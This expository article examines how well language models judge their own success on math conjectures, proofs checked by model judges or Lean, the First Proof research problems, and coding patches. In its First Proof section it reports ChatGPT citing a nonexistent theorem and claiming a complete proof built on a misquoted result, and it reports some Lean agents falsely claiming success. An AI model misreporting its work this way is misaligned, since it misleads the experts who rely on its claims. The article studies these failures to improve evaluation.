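Every problem was on the list because the model's own estimate for it was high. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) explains that when people choose options this way, accepting every one whose estimated value passes a threshold, those options are on average worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) had already shown in *The Optimizer's Curse* that picking the highest estimates leads to disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased.

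Suppose there are 1,000 open problems. The model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tractable ones and a 5% chance of solving each of 900 hard ones, but it mistakes 40 tractable problems for hard ones and 40 hard problems for tractable ones. Its mean forecast over the whole pool is 10.5%, which equals the expected success rate, so the overconfidence gap is zero. The model then lists the 100 problems that it rates at 60%. Sixty are tractable and 40 are hard, so it would solve 38 on average, and the overconfidence gap on the list is 22 points.

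The model should still have corrected for this. If it had allowed for its own mistakes, it would have forecast 38% for every problem that looked tractable, and its forecasts would have been calibrated on the list as well. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind. But selection limits how far the 51-point gap generalises. The gap applies when a mathematician asks the model which problems it could solve. It could be much smaller for problems that the mathematician brings, but the study has no data on those.

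Whether people appear overconfident can depend on how the questions were chosen. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 students a typical set of general-knowledge questions, of the sort that test-writers select to be somewhat difficult. Mean confidence was 66.7%, but only 52.9% of the answers were right. The students also judged which of two German cities was larger, for pairs made from a random sample of cities. On these questions, mean confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of the answers were right.

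But the city questions were also easier. When the researchers chose city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence for selection, but the hard-easy effect predicts the same result. That effect could also explain much of the gap in the conjecture study, since Michael and colleagues found that language models are most overconfident on the hardest tests. Khaitan and colleagues had no easier or shorter problems for comparison, so their result cannot show whether length contributes to the gap beyond the effect of difficulty.

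Because the threshold ruled out forecasts below 50%, a model that solved nine of 87 problems was bound to have a gap of at least 40 points. The request for 100 problems may also have contributed to the gap, since a model that knew of only 30 suitable problems would still have had to list 100. Nearly half of the forecasts were below 60%. The study also can't show what a forecast of 20% from this model would mean. If the model correctly gives low probabilities to hopeless problems, it would rank the full range of open problems better than the AUROC of 0.714 suggests.

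A user who tries to correct for the bias from experience can make it look worse. *Naive Calibration* (2022) models an entrepreneur who has data only on projects that looked good enough to pursue. When returns fall short of the estimates, the entrepreneur raises the threshold for pursuing a project. This stricter selection makes the next estimates look even more inflated, so the entrepreneur raises the threshold again. A mathematician who tried only the problems a model rated highest could make the same mistake. Trying some low-rated problems as well would show how accurate the low forecasts are.

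### Related problems, one model and unequal effort

Some of the conjectures were closely related. One compactness argument solved two of the nine solved conjectures, and one analysis of normal forms solved another three, so the nine solutions come from about six ideas. If the outcomes were independent and the forecasts were right, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would be about 1 in 10^24. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation doesn't account for related conjectures. The overconfidence is too large for those relationships to matter much. Their 95% interval for the success rate, which also assumes independence, is 5.5% to 18.5%. Even if the true rate were 37%, twice the upper limit, the mean forecast would still be about 25 points too high.

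The evidence for ranking is much weaker. When the researchers grouped related problems and resampled the groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which is compatible with both random guessing and excellent ranking.

Only one model took part, but others show a similar pattern. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, though most predicted it better than chance. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be unique to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, though the size of its error may be.

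A stronger model could shrink the gap by solving more problems, without getting better at predicting which ones it can solve. A newer internal model produced the October 2026 manuscripts announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions come to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted. A model that gave each of those problems a 60% chance of being solved would have been even more overconfident than the one in the study, although the two sets of problems and the effort spent on them differed.

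Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many attempts, agents or tokens went into each problem. The model's forecasts were for one or two focused sessions, but the work lasted almost three weeks. If most problems got less work than the forecasts assumed, some of the 51-point gap reflects too little work rather than poor judgement. If they got more, the gap understates the model's overconfidence. Uneven effort could also have produced the ranking, because a model that works longest on the problems it ranks highest will tend to solve more of them, even if they were no easier to begin with. The researchers accept that their data therefore don't prove that following the forecasts would save computation.

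A fixed budget would remove this doubt. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per attempt, and the models resolved 147 (30%). On a random subset of 100, the best model resolved 44% with a limit of $200. Researchers could ask a model for a forecast before each attempt on this benchmark, keeping the budget the same throughout. Because the conjectures come from an existing collection, the model could not choose the ones it overrates.

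## Confidence in finished proofs, with and without a proof checker

The forecasts on open conjectures came before any work on them. A model that has written a proof has more evidence to judge by, so its confidence can improve. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in its answers to mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500 before it solved them, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 examine confidence after the proof is written, one with models that wrote informal proofs and the other with agents that wrote Lean.

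### 398 theorems and a panel of judges

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at two computer science conferences that year. Each challenge gives the model the theorem, its definitions and the earlier work it cites, but not the lemmas that lead to the proof. If the theorem is about a particular algorithm, the challenge includes only the claim that such an algorithm exists, so the model also has to design it.

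The judge is also a model, GPT-5.5. After a preliminary step checks that results quoted from earlier papers match the originals, three separate runs read the problem and the proof, each instructed to treat any uncertain step as unproved. The proof passes if at least two runs accept it. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because a sample of ten would contain no flawed proofs about 35% of the time even if one accepted proof in ten were flawed. The researchers report no similar check of rejected proofs.

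To measure calibration, Yang and colleagues ran each model once more on all 398 challenges. The model stated a probability while writing each proof, before the judges saw it. The paper does not print the question the model answered. The score is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the proofs by confidence into bands of about 40, squared the gap between mean confidence and acceptance rate in each band, averaged the squares and took the root. This measure is related to ECE but penalises large gaps more heavily. The effort levels in the table control how much a model reasons before it answers.

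| Model and effort | Proofs accepted | RMS calibration error | Typical error of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
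| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 1.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The last column is a baseline calculated from the acceptance rates. It gives the error to expect from a model that states its overall acceptance rate, a, as its confidence in every proof. This error isn't zero, because accepted proofs fall unevenly into the bands by chance. With nine bands and 398 proofs, the typical error is √(8a(1 − a)/397).

### The base-rate trap

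Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors in the table, but they show very little about whether it can tell its good proofs from its bad ones. At xhigh effort, the judges accepted nine of its 398 proofs, and its error was 2.0%. A model that stated 2% confidence in every proof would typically have an error of about 2.1%, without identifying any of the nine good proofs. Opus may have done better than that, but the score does not show it, as Yang and colleagues also warn. Opus does deserve credit for not claiming much, since stating 90% for every proof would have given it an error of about 88%.

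GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error of 4.3% at xhigh effort is ambiguous in the same way. At Sol's other two settings and both of GPT-5.5's, the constant forecast would have been clearly better than the model's own figures. Sol's acceptance rate rose with each increase in effort, but its calibration error fell from 11.7% to 4.3% and then rose to 10.8%. One run per setting is too few to tell whether longer reasoning improves or worsens calibration.

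The errors do limit how large the overconfidence could be, because the gap between mean confidence and the acceptance rate can't exceed the RMS error. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had 10.8% of its proofs accepted, so its mean confidence was at most about 30%. That is less than half the 62% average in the conjecture study, where a closely related model chose its own problems and could not forecast below 50%.

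Any score that measures only calibration is easy to do well on when successes are rare. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, measured RMS calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 8% of them correctly with a mean confidence of 93%, for an error of 83%. When the researchers replaced its confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error fell to 45%. It fell because the random numbers were lower on average, even though they contained no information about any answer.

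Choosing between two methods by ECE can also favor the less useful one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models got 28% right. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement. But stated confidence stayed close to the base rate, and the discrimination term in its Brier score was half as large as agreement's. Agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

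### Agents that could run Lean

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems from advanced textbooks and lecture notes. Human experts had already written each theorem's statement in Lean, and the model had to supply the proof, along with any definitions and lemmas missing from Lean's library. Each run could cost up to $200 and normally ended with a report of "solved" or "unsolved".

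The agents could check their work throughout, using a scratchpad for running pieces of Lean code and a command that compiled the whole solution. In repeated runs on 72 of the tasks, the two models tested used this command every time.

A proof file could compile for the agent and still fail the final grading, which was separate and stricter. The grader copied the agent's proof files into a clean workspace, checked that the theorem and its definitions were unchanged and that the proof used only permitted axioms, and had a second program recheck accepted proofs.

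Of 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 matched the grader's verdict. All ten errors were false claims of success, four of them by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Arnal and colleagues do not trace the cause of each error. Another 100 runs, 98 of them by Claude Fable 5, have no recorded report. Even if all 100 missing reports had been wrong, 96% of the total would have been right.

The base-rate trap does not explain this result. The agents solved 1,700 of the 3,069 tasks they attempted, so always reporting "solved" would have been right 55% of the time. If "solved" counts as a forecast of 100% and "unsolved" as 0%, the reports have a Brier score of 0.003, while always forecasting 55% would score about 0.25.

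### What the two results can be compared on

The evidence suggests that agents with access to a reliable checker nearly always report its result correctly. It doesn't show that models judge formal proofs far better than informal ones, because an agent whose file has just compiled doesn't have to estimate anything. The models in TCSAlgBench had to predict the vote of a panel that could itself be wrong. If that panel sometimes splits on a borderline proof, even an ideal forecaster can't be certain of the verdict.

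The difference in models explains only part of the contrast, because two configurations appear in both tests. Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort reported its result correctly on all 341 Lean tasks, of which it solved 150, and GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort did so on all but one. The tasks differ more, since the Lean agents could work from the textbook's informal proof, whereas the others had to discover a proof. The TCSAlgBench models may also have had some feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance rate of 18.1% at max effort is close to the 18.8% it reached when a model criticised its drafts over ten rounds, and far from its 5.8% in a single attempt, so its confidence probably came after criticism as well.

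Reporting whether a finished file contains a complete proof is also much easier than forecasting success. Arnal and colleagues made agents continue if they gave up before spending a tenth of the budget. This happened in 835 runs, 118 of which (14%) went on to produce an accepted proof. For GPT-6 Astra, 12 of 13 did. The agents that later succeeded had been right that their proofs were incomplete, but wrong if they thought further work was pointless.

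A cleaner test would take Lean away from the same agents and ask them whether their files were correct. Arnal and colleagues ran agents on the 72 tasks without either way of executing Lean, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successes fell from 43 or 44 to 4. But they give the accuracy of self-reports only for the main runs. Asking agents for a probability just before each compilation would also work and would require almost nothing extra.

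Formal checking is still expensive. The main runs cost $125,606 in total, or about $74 for each accepted proof. Yang and colleagues also translated 221 of their research-level theorems into Lean, and their baseline agents proved none of them. Their comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, which solved 281 of the 341 textbook tasks.

### When Lean accepts the wrong theorem

Before the agents started on AutoformBench, human experts had checked that each Lean statement meant what the textbook meant. Most users with an informal theorem don't have that check. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a familiar fact, that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One is right. Another omits the requirement that the set be non-empty, which makes it false. The third is trivially true because the supposed maximum point can be whichever point it is compared with. All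 three look plausible and compile as statements. The trivial version is more dangerous than the false one, because Lean would accept its one-line proof but will never accept a proof of the false version.

Khaitan and colleagues audited their Lean files for this kind of error. One model translated each Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to reproduce any discrepancy rather than repair it. Another model compared the translation with the original conjecture and listed missing hypotheses, altered conclusions and conditions that had lost their content. On an earlier draft, the audit caught two defects:

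- A statement about surface area left out a rescaling between two coordinate systems, which would have made one of its hypotheses vacuous.
- A theorem about varifolds, which are generalised surfaces that can carry fractional weights, left out the claim that the weights in its example are not whole numbers.

The researchers corrected both, and all 13 final files passed.

Two of those 13 are the problems that the researchers dropped because their own wording left out a condition. One is whether a varifold that touches a smooth surface to infinite order at a point must lie inside that surface near the point. The original conjecture assumes whole-number weights, but the researchers' wording omitted this. The model stacked parallel planes above a flat plane at heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with weights e⁻⁴, e⁻¹⁶, e⁻⁶⁴ and so on. The weights shrink so fast that the contact is of infinite order,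 yet the stack never lies inside the base plane. Lean verified every step, and the audit correctly found that the Lean statement matched the wording, but neither check could detect an error in the wording itself.

A proof can also pass the check while relying on hypotheses that Lean hasn't verified. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and for all the main theorems in the study it lists only the three standard ones. The list doesn't include the known results that most of the proofs assume, because these are written into the theorems as hypotheses. One of the magnetic problems, for example, depends on a compactness lemma. Lean has verified that the theorem follows if the lemma holds, but the list of axioms would be the same if the lemma were false.

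Even after Lean has checked every step of a proof, a reader can have real doubt about the result. Suppose the proof assumes three known results, and the reader is 98% sure that each is true and correctly transcribed. The reader is also 95% sure that the main statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem. If these doubts are independent, the reader should be about 89% sure that the proof establishes that theorem (0.98³ × 0.95).

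How often translations go wrong depends heavily on the translator. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. One agent's Lean compiled for 87.2% of them, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. The judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases, and when they were wrong, they had usually rejected a good translation. Newer models do much better. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of those GPT-5.2 produced in one attempt.

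Translation errors can also be more common in incorrect proof steps, where they do the most harm. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the software corrected it, contrary to its instructions. A checker given only the corrected version will then approve a step that the student got wrong.

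Lean can expose some wrong formal statements without anyone reading them. If a problem has a single correct answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies this test to machine-translated competition problems. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and of two different answers for 5.4%. So at least one in nine of the statements with a verified answer misstated its problem. The test can't be used on a theorem that simply asserts something, because there is no second answer to try.

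## First Proof and the penalty for wrong proofs

When nobody has translated a proof into Lean, an expert has to read it. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026, uses expert readers to test AI systems on research problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the mathematicians' own research that they had solved but not published. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, so a model couldn't look them up before then.

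A grader can't just compare an AI's solution with the author's, because a true statement can have many proofs and a false one many counterexamples. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that a human expert has to judge each solution. They kept their own proofs to about five pages. The organisers raised the limit to eight pages for the second batch and twelve for the third.

### The first batch, February

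OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published ten attempts on 14 February. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI first believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof. It still gave at least five other attempts a high chance of being correct, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also puts the number at about five after expert review.

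One withdrawal is weak evidence of overconfidence. If OpenAI's researchers had thought six proofs were each 80% likely to be correct, independently of one another, they should have expected a 74% chance of at least one failure. The confidence was also theirs rather than the model's. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

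Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia offered no solution to four of the problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes this self-filtering as one of the agent's main design principles. One part of Aletheia writes a proof and another checks it. A run ends without a solution if the agent returns "No solution found" or the time limit passes, so a missing solution can mean either low confidence or a search that ran out of time. If the run produces a proof, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviews it in the role of a journal referee and rates it correct, fixable or wrong.

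The researchers ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models, and both left problems 1, 3, 4 and 6 blank. One version had written a proof for problem 3, but the final review rated it wrong and removed it. Each version proposed solutions to the other six problems. Experts judged nine of these twelve correct, one of them by five votes to two. One of the three failures was a proof for problem 7 with a critical flaw. The final review had rated this proof fixable, but the model's revision left the flaw in place. For Google's total of six solved problems, the researchers used their own expertise to choose the better of the two solutions to each problem.

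Problem 7 also took roughly ten times more computation than Aletheia had needed before, partly because the proofs needed more rounds to pass the checker. Repeated attempts make a checker's approval less informative. If a checker accepts one flawed draft in ten and an agent submits seven flawed drafts, there is a 52% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the checks are independent. Agents that review their own work may filter out almost nothing. In an experiment reported in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents approving their own intermediate claims rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh verifier later rejected 20 of the 206 claims it rechecked.

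Two of the problems that Aletheia left blank, 4 and 6, are among the five that OpenAI's model probably solved. Feng and colleagues accept such losses. They suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy, because experts have little time to verify proofs.

None of the seven experts who read Aletheia's solution to problem 8 reported an error, but two thought the argument too sketchy to pass. First Proof had set no formal grading scheme, and according to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet.

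### The second batch, June

For the second batch, First Proof ran the systems itself and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system wrote it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts.

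| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors asked referees to imagine that a mathematician in the field had fixed the gap. The revisions were minor if the referee would be confident enough not to read the correction.

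Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed. Errors in OpenAI's API prevented ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which the organisers thought it would probably have solved, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best score as six or seven. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes on the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered, compared with four for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro.

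The rejected submissions differed greatly in honesty. No system proved problem 4, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that the main result remained unproved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem. The editors rejected both submissions. On problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a key result, leaving out exceptions that the original allows. The editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

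OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged such claims, since it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The editors mention an admitted gap in several of the harnesses' failures, but in none of ChatGPT's five. Under June's rules, a blank, an honest partial proof and a confident wrong proof all failed, so a system had nothing to gain by admitting a gap. First Proof published the referee reports, which researchers have since used to test AI graders.

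### The third batch, October

In October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues explain that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a blank scored zero, and a submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on its own, and two academic harnesses, ProofCouncil and MerLean, used it as their base model. Siege is a set of proof-writing instructions from Anthropic for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Only Siege left problems blank, declining numbers 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10.

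| System | Correct | Not correct | Blank | Correct minus not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The last column simplifies the scoring by adding one point for each correct proof and subtracting one for each of the others. First Proof's actual scores are averages over referees and can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so their totals would differ.

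On the simplified count, if each wrong proof loses b points, Siege scores 3 − 2b and MerLean scores 4 − 6b. Siege therefore beats MerLean when b exceeds 0.25, despite solving one problem fewer. It beats GPT-6 Astra, which scores 7 − 3b, only when b exceeds 4. It can't beat ProofCouncil at any penalty, because ProofCouncil had more correct proofs and fewer wrong ones.

### When to submit

Suppose a correct proof earns a points, a wrong one loses b, and a blank scores zero. A system whose confidence in its proof is p can expect pa − (1 − p)b points from submitting it. This is positive when

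p > b/(a + b).

If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one earns, the threshold is 50%. If it loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%. In June the penalty b was zero, so any chance of success justified submitting. If a correct proof with blemishes earns only half a point and a wrong one still loses a full point, the threshold is 67%.

Here p is confidence in the proof, so a model that is 82% sure of a theorem but only 40% sure of its proof should leave the problem blank when a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one earns. An overconfident model loses points by submitting wrong proofs. The model in the conjecture study gave every problem at least a 50% chance and solved 10% of them. If it were as confident in its finished proofs and only 10% were correct, it would submit all of them and lose an average of 0.8 points per problem. The same payoffs can serve as a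 reward in training.

### What a wrong proof should cost

The right value of b depends on how much expert time a wrong proof wastes compared with how much a correct one saves. Suppose a correct proof saves an expert V days of work, and checking any proof takes c days. A correct proof then saves a net a = V − c days, a wrong one wastes b = c days, and the threshold simplifies to c/V. Equal stakes (a = b) are therefore right when a proof takes half as long to check as it would take to find.

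This ratio varies widely. Several contributors to the June batch recorded how long they took to solve their own problems, which gives a rough measure of V. The table shows the threshold for each problem, assuming a check takes two days.

| June problem | Time the authors needed | Threshold for a two-day check |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | not worth checking |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks, at a third of working time | 60% |
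| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 9% |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2% |

The June referees worked faster than this, since they met for two days and could each have up to four submissions to read. But they were specialists, and the submissions were at most 12 pages long. Even when a referee needs days to find a flaw, the delay alone doesn't justify a high threshold. If experts have worked on a problem for months, a proof with a 5% chance of being correct may be worth two days of checking.

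Flaws that referees miss are a better reason for a heavy penalty. If a referee overlooks a flaw with probability f, and each overlooked flaw wastes L days of other people's work, the threshold becomes (c + fL)/(V + fL). For a proof that is worth 20 days and takes three days to check, the threshold is 15% if referees never miss a flaw. If they miss one flawed proof in ten, and each of those wastes 100 days, the threshold rises to 43%.

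A failed proof might still save time. One referee thought that ProofCouncil's June submission for problem 10 had the right approach, but that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it. The contributor had expected a strong graduate student to need two or three weeks to solve the problem from scratch.

A queue of unread proofs raises the threshold, because a referee who spends time reading one proof can't spend that time on another. GPT-6 Astra's ten October solutions cost $36 in total, so the supply of proofs is hardly a constraint. If proofs with a 60% chance of being correct are waiting, a proof of similar value with a 20% chance should wait behind them, even if it would be worth reading on its own. A company that publishes proofs in bulk doesn't compensate readers for the time they lose. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within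 four days of its mass release in October.

Because V and c differ between readers, no single threshold suits everyone. A submission under First Proof's rules shows at most that the system thought its proof more likely right than wrong. If it also stated a probability, each reader could decide whether the proof was worth their time.

### Was Siege right to decline?

Each of the five problems that Siege declined was solved by at least one other system. ProofCouncil missed only one problem in the whole batch, so it solved at least four of these five. GPT-6 Astra solved at least two of them. A mathematician who relied only on Siege would have missed these proofs.

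But Siege had to judge its own chances, and other systems' success is weak evidence of what Siege could do. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and still solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. On the simplified count, Siege would have gained from submitting five more proofs only if at least three had been correct. Three of the five proofs it did submit were correct. If Siege could not tell which problems it could solve, its success rate on the other five would also have been about 60%, and submitting them would have gained it one point on average. If its chance on each was only 20%, submitting them would have lost it three points on average.

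Weak evidence suggests that Siege declined the harder problems. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the same batch and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. Ansatz solved all but problems 4 and 9 within its initial time limit, and Siege had declined both. If Siege had chosen its five blanks at random, there would have been a 22% chance of including both problems, so the overlap could easily be luck. First Proof could test this directly by asking a system for its best draft and a probability that the draft is correct whenever it declines a problem. Referees could then grade a sample of those drafts without counting them in the score.

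### What ten problems can show

Ten problems are enough to show that ProofCouncil is better than Humanize. The 95% interval for the success rate is 55% to nearly 100% for ProofCouncil and 0% to 31% for Humanize. Ten problems are too few to show that ProofCouncil is better than GPT-6 Astra. If ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as GPT-6 Astra and two more, the systems differ only on those two. If they were equally good, one or the other would win both half the time.

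There is even less evidence about abstention. Siege submitted five proofs and three were correct, so the confidence interval for its success rate on problems it chooses to submit runs from 15% to 95%. It would take about 190 submissions to reliably distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 50%, which is 19 batches of ten problems if the system answered every one.

Comparing the batches doesn't isolate the effect of length either. ProofCouncil went from six correct solutions in June to nine in October, while the limit on the authors' proofs rose from eight pages to twelve. But its main base model also changed, from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, and the problems were new. In late April, the problems' authors had tried the June problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten that made the final list. The June success rates therefore apply to problems that those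 models had already failed to solve quickly, and a system's record on them may understate how often its proofs of easier lemmas are correct.

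## Coding agents estimating whether their own changes work

A benchmark for coding agents can check each patch (a proposed change to the code) by running hidden tests. Outside a benchmark, those tests often don't exist yet, so someone has to judge the patch by reading it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents judge patches this way.

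One study had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across four files, and each run lasted up to about 15 minutes. Other agents, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the probability of success. They could read files, search the code and look through its history, but could not run anything or see the hidden tests.

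One of these agents gave its estimate before the work began, from the task description and the code alone. Others gave theirs after seeing the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. A reviewer gave its estimate after seeing the finished patch applied to the code, so that estimate is one copy's confidence in another copy's work. The agent that wrote the patch could run code, so it may have known things that the reviewer didn't.

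### Before, during and after the work

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

In estimates made after the work, the three models were overconfident by 38, 55 and 34 points. Their Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by estimating 50% every time.

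The reviewers also could barely tell good patches from bad ones. The 95% interval for AUROC after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, and both include 0.5, which is chance level. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work, even though they had less information, but the intervals for those earlier scores are just as wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT, 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude). If seeing the patch made no difference, three independent models would all score better before the work one time in eight, and these models would do so more often because they attempted the same tasks.

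Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one example, the task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was getting the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw a patch with sensible-looking logic and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. The reviewer could not tell from the patch whether the name was right, so it had little reason to be more confident than the first agent.

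Confidence fell steadily while the work was under way.

| Model | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline isn't good evidence that the agents were growing more aware of trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two, but with only 22 successes, that could be luck.

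These estimates also break the rule from Christiano and colleagues that the best guess of a later estimate is the current one. Claude's mean estimate fell 41 points over half a run, then rose 44 when a reviewer saw the finished patch, and a forecaster who knew the pattern could have predicted both changes. The prompts may explain part of this, because they told the agents watching a run to look for signs of confusion, and half-finished work probably shows many.

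Some of the recorded failures may have been good patches. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, often because the tests enforce details that the task description never mentions. If 25 of the 100 tasks were impossible to pass for this reason, excluding them would raise the success rates to 47%, 29% and 36%, and the mean estimates after the work would still be 25 to 48 points too high. The AUROC values are more open to doubt, because no reviewer can foresee an unstated requirement. Other broken tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

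### Asking for bugs, and simple recalibration

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to find problems in the patch before giving a probability. One task was to make the online catalogue OpenLibrary return an extra identifier in its search results, and the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a tidy one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

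Bug-hunting raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents and lowered the mean estimates to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But any change that lowers an overconfident model's estimates will improve its ECE, even if the reviewer finds no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches to see whether the prompt added information.

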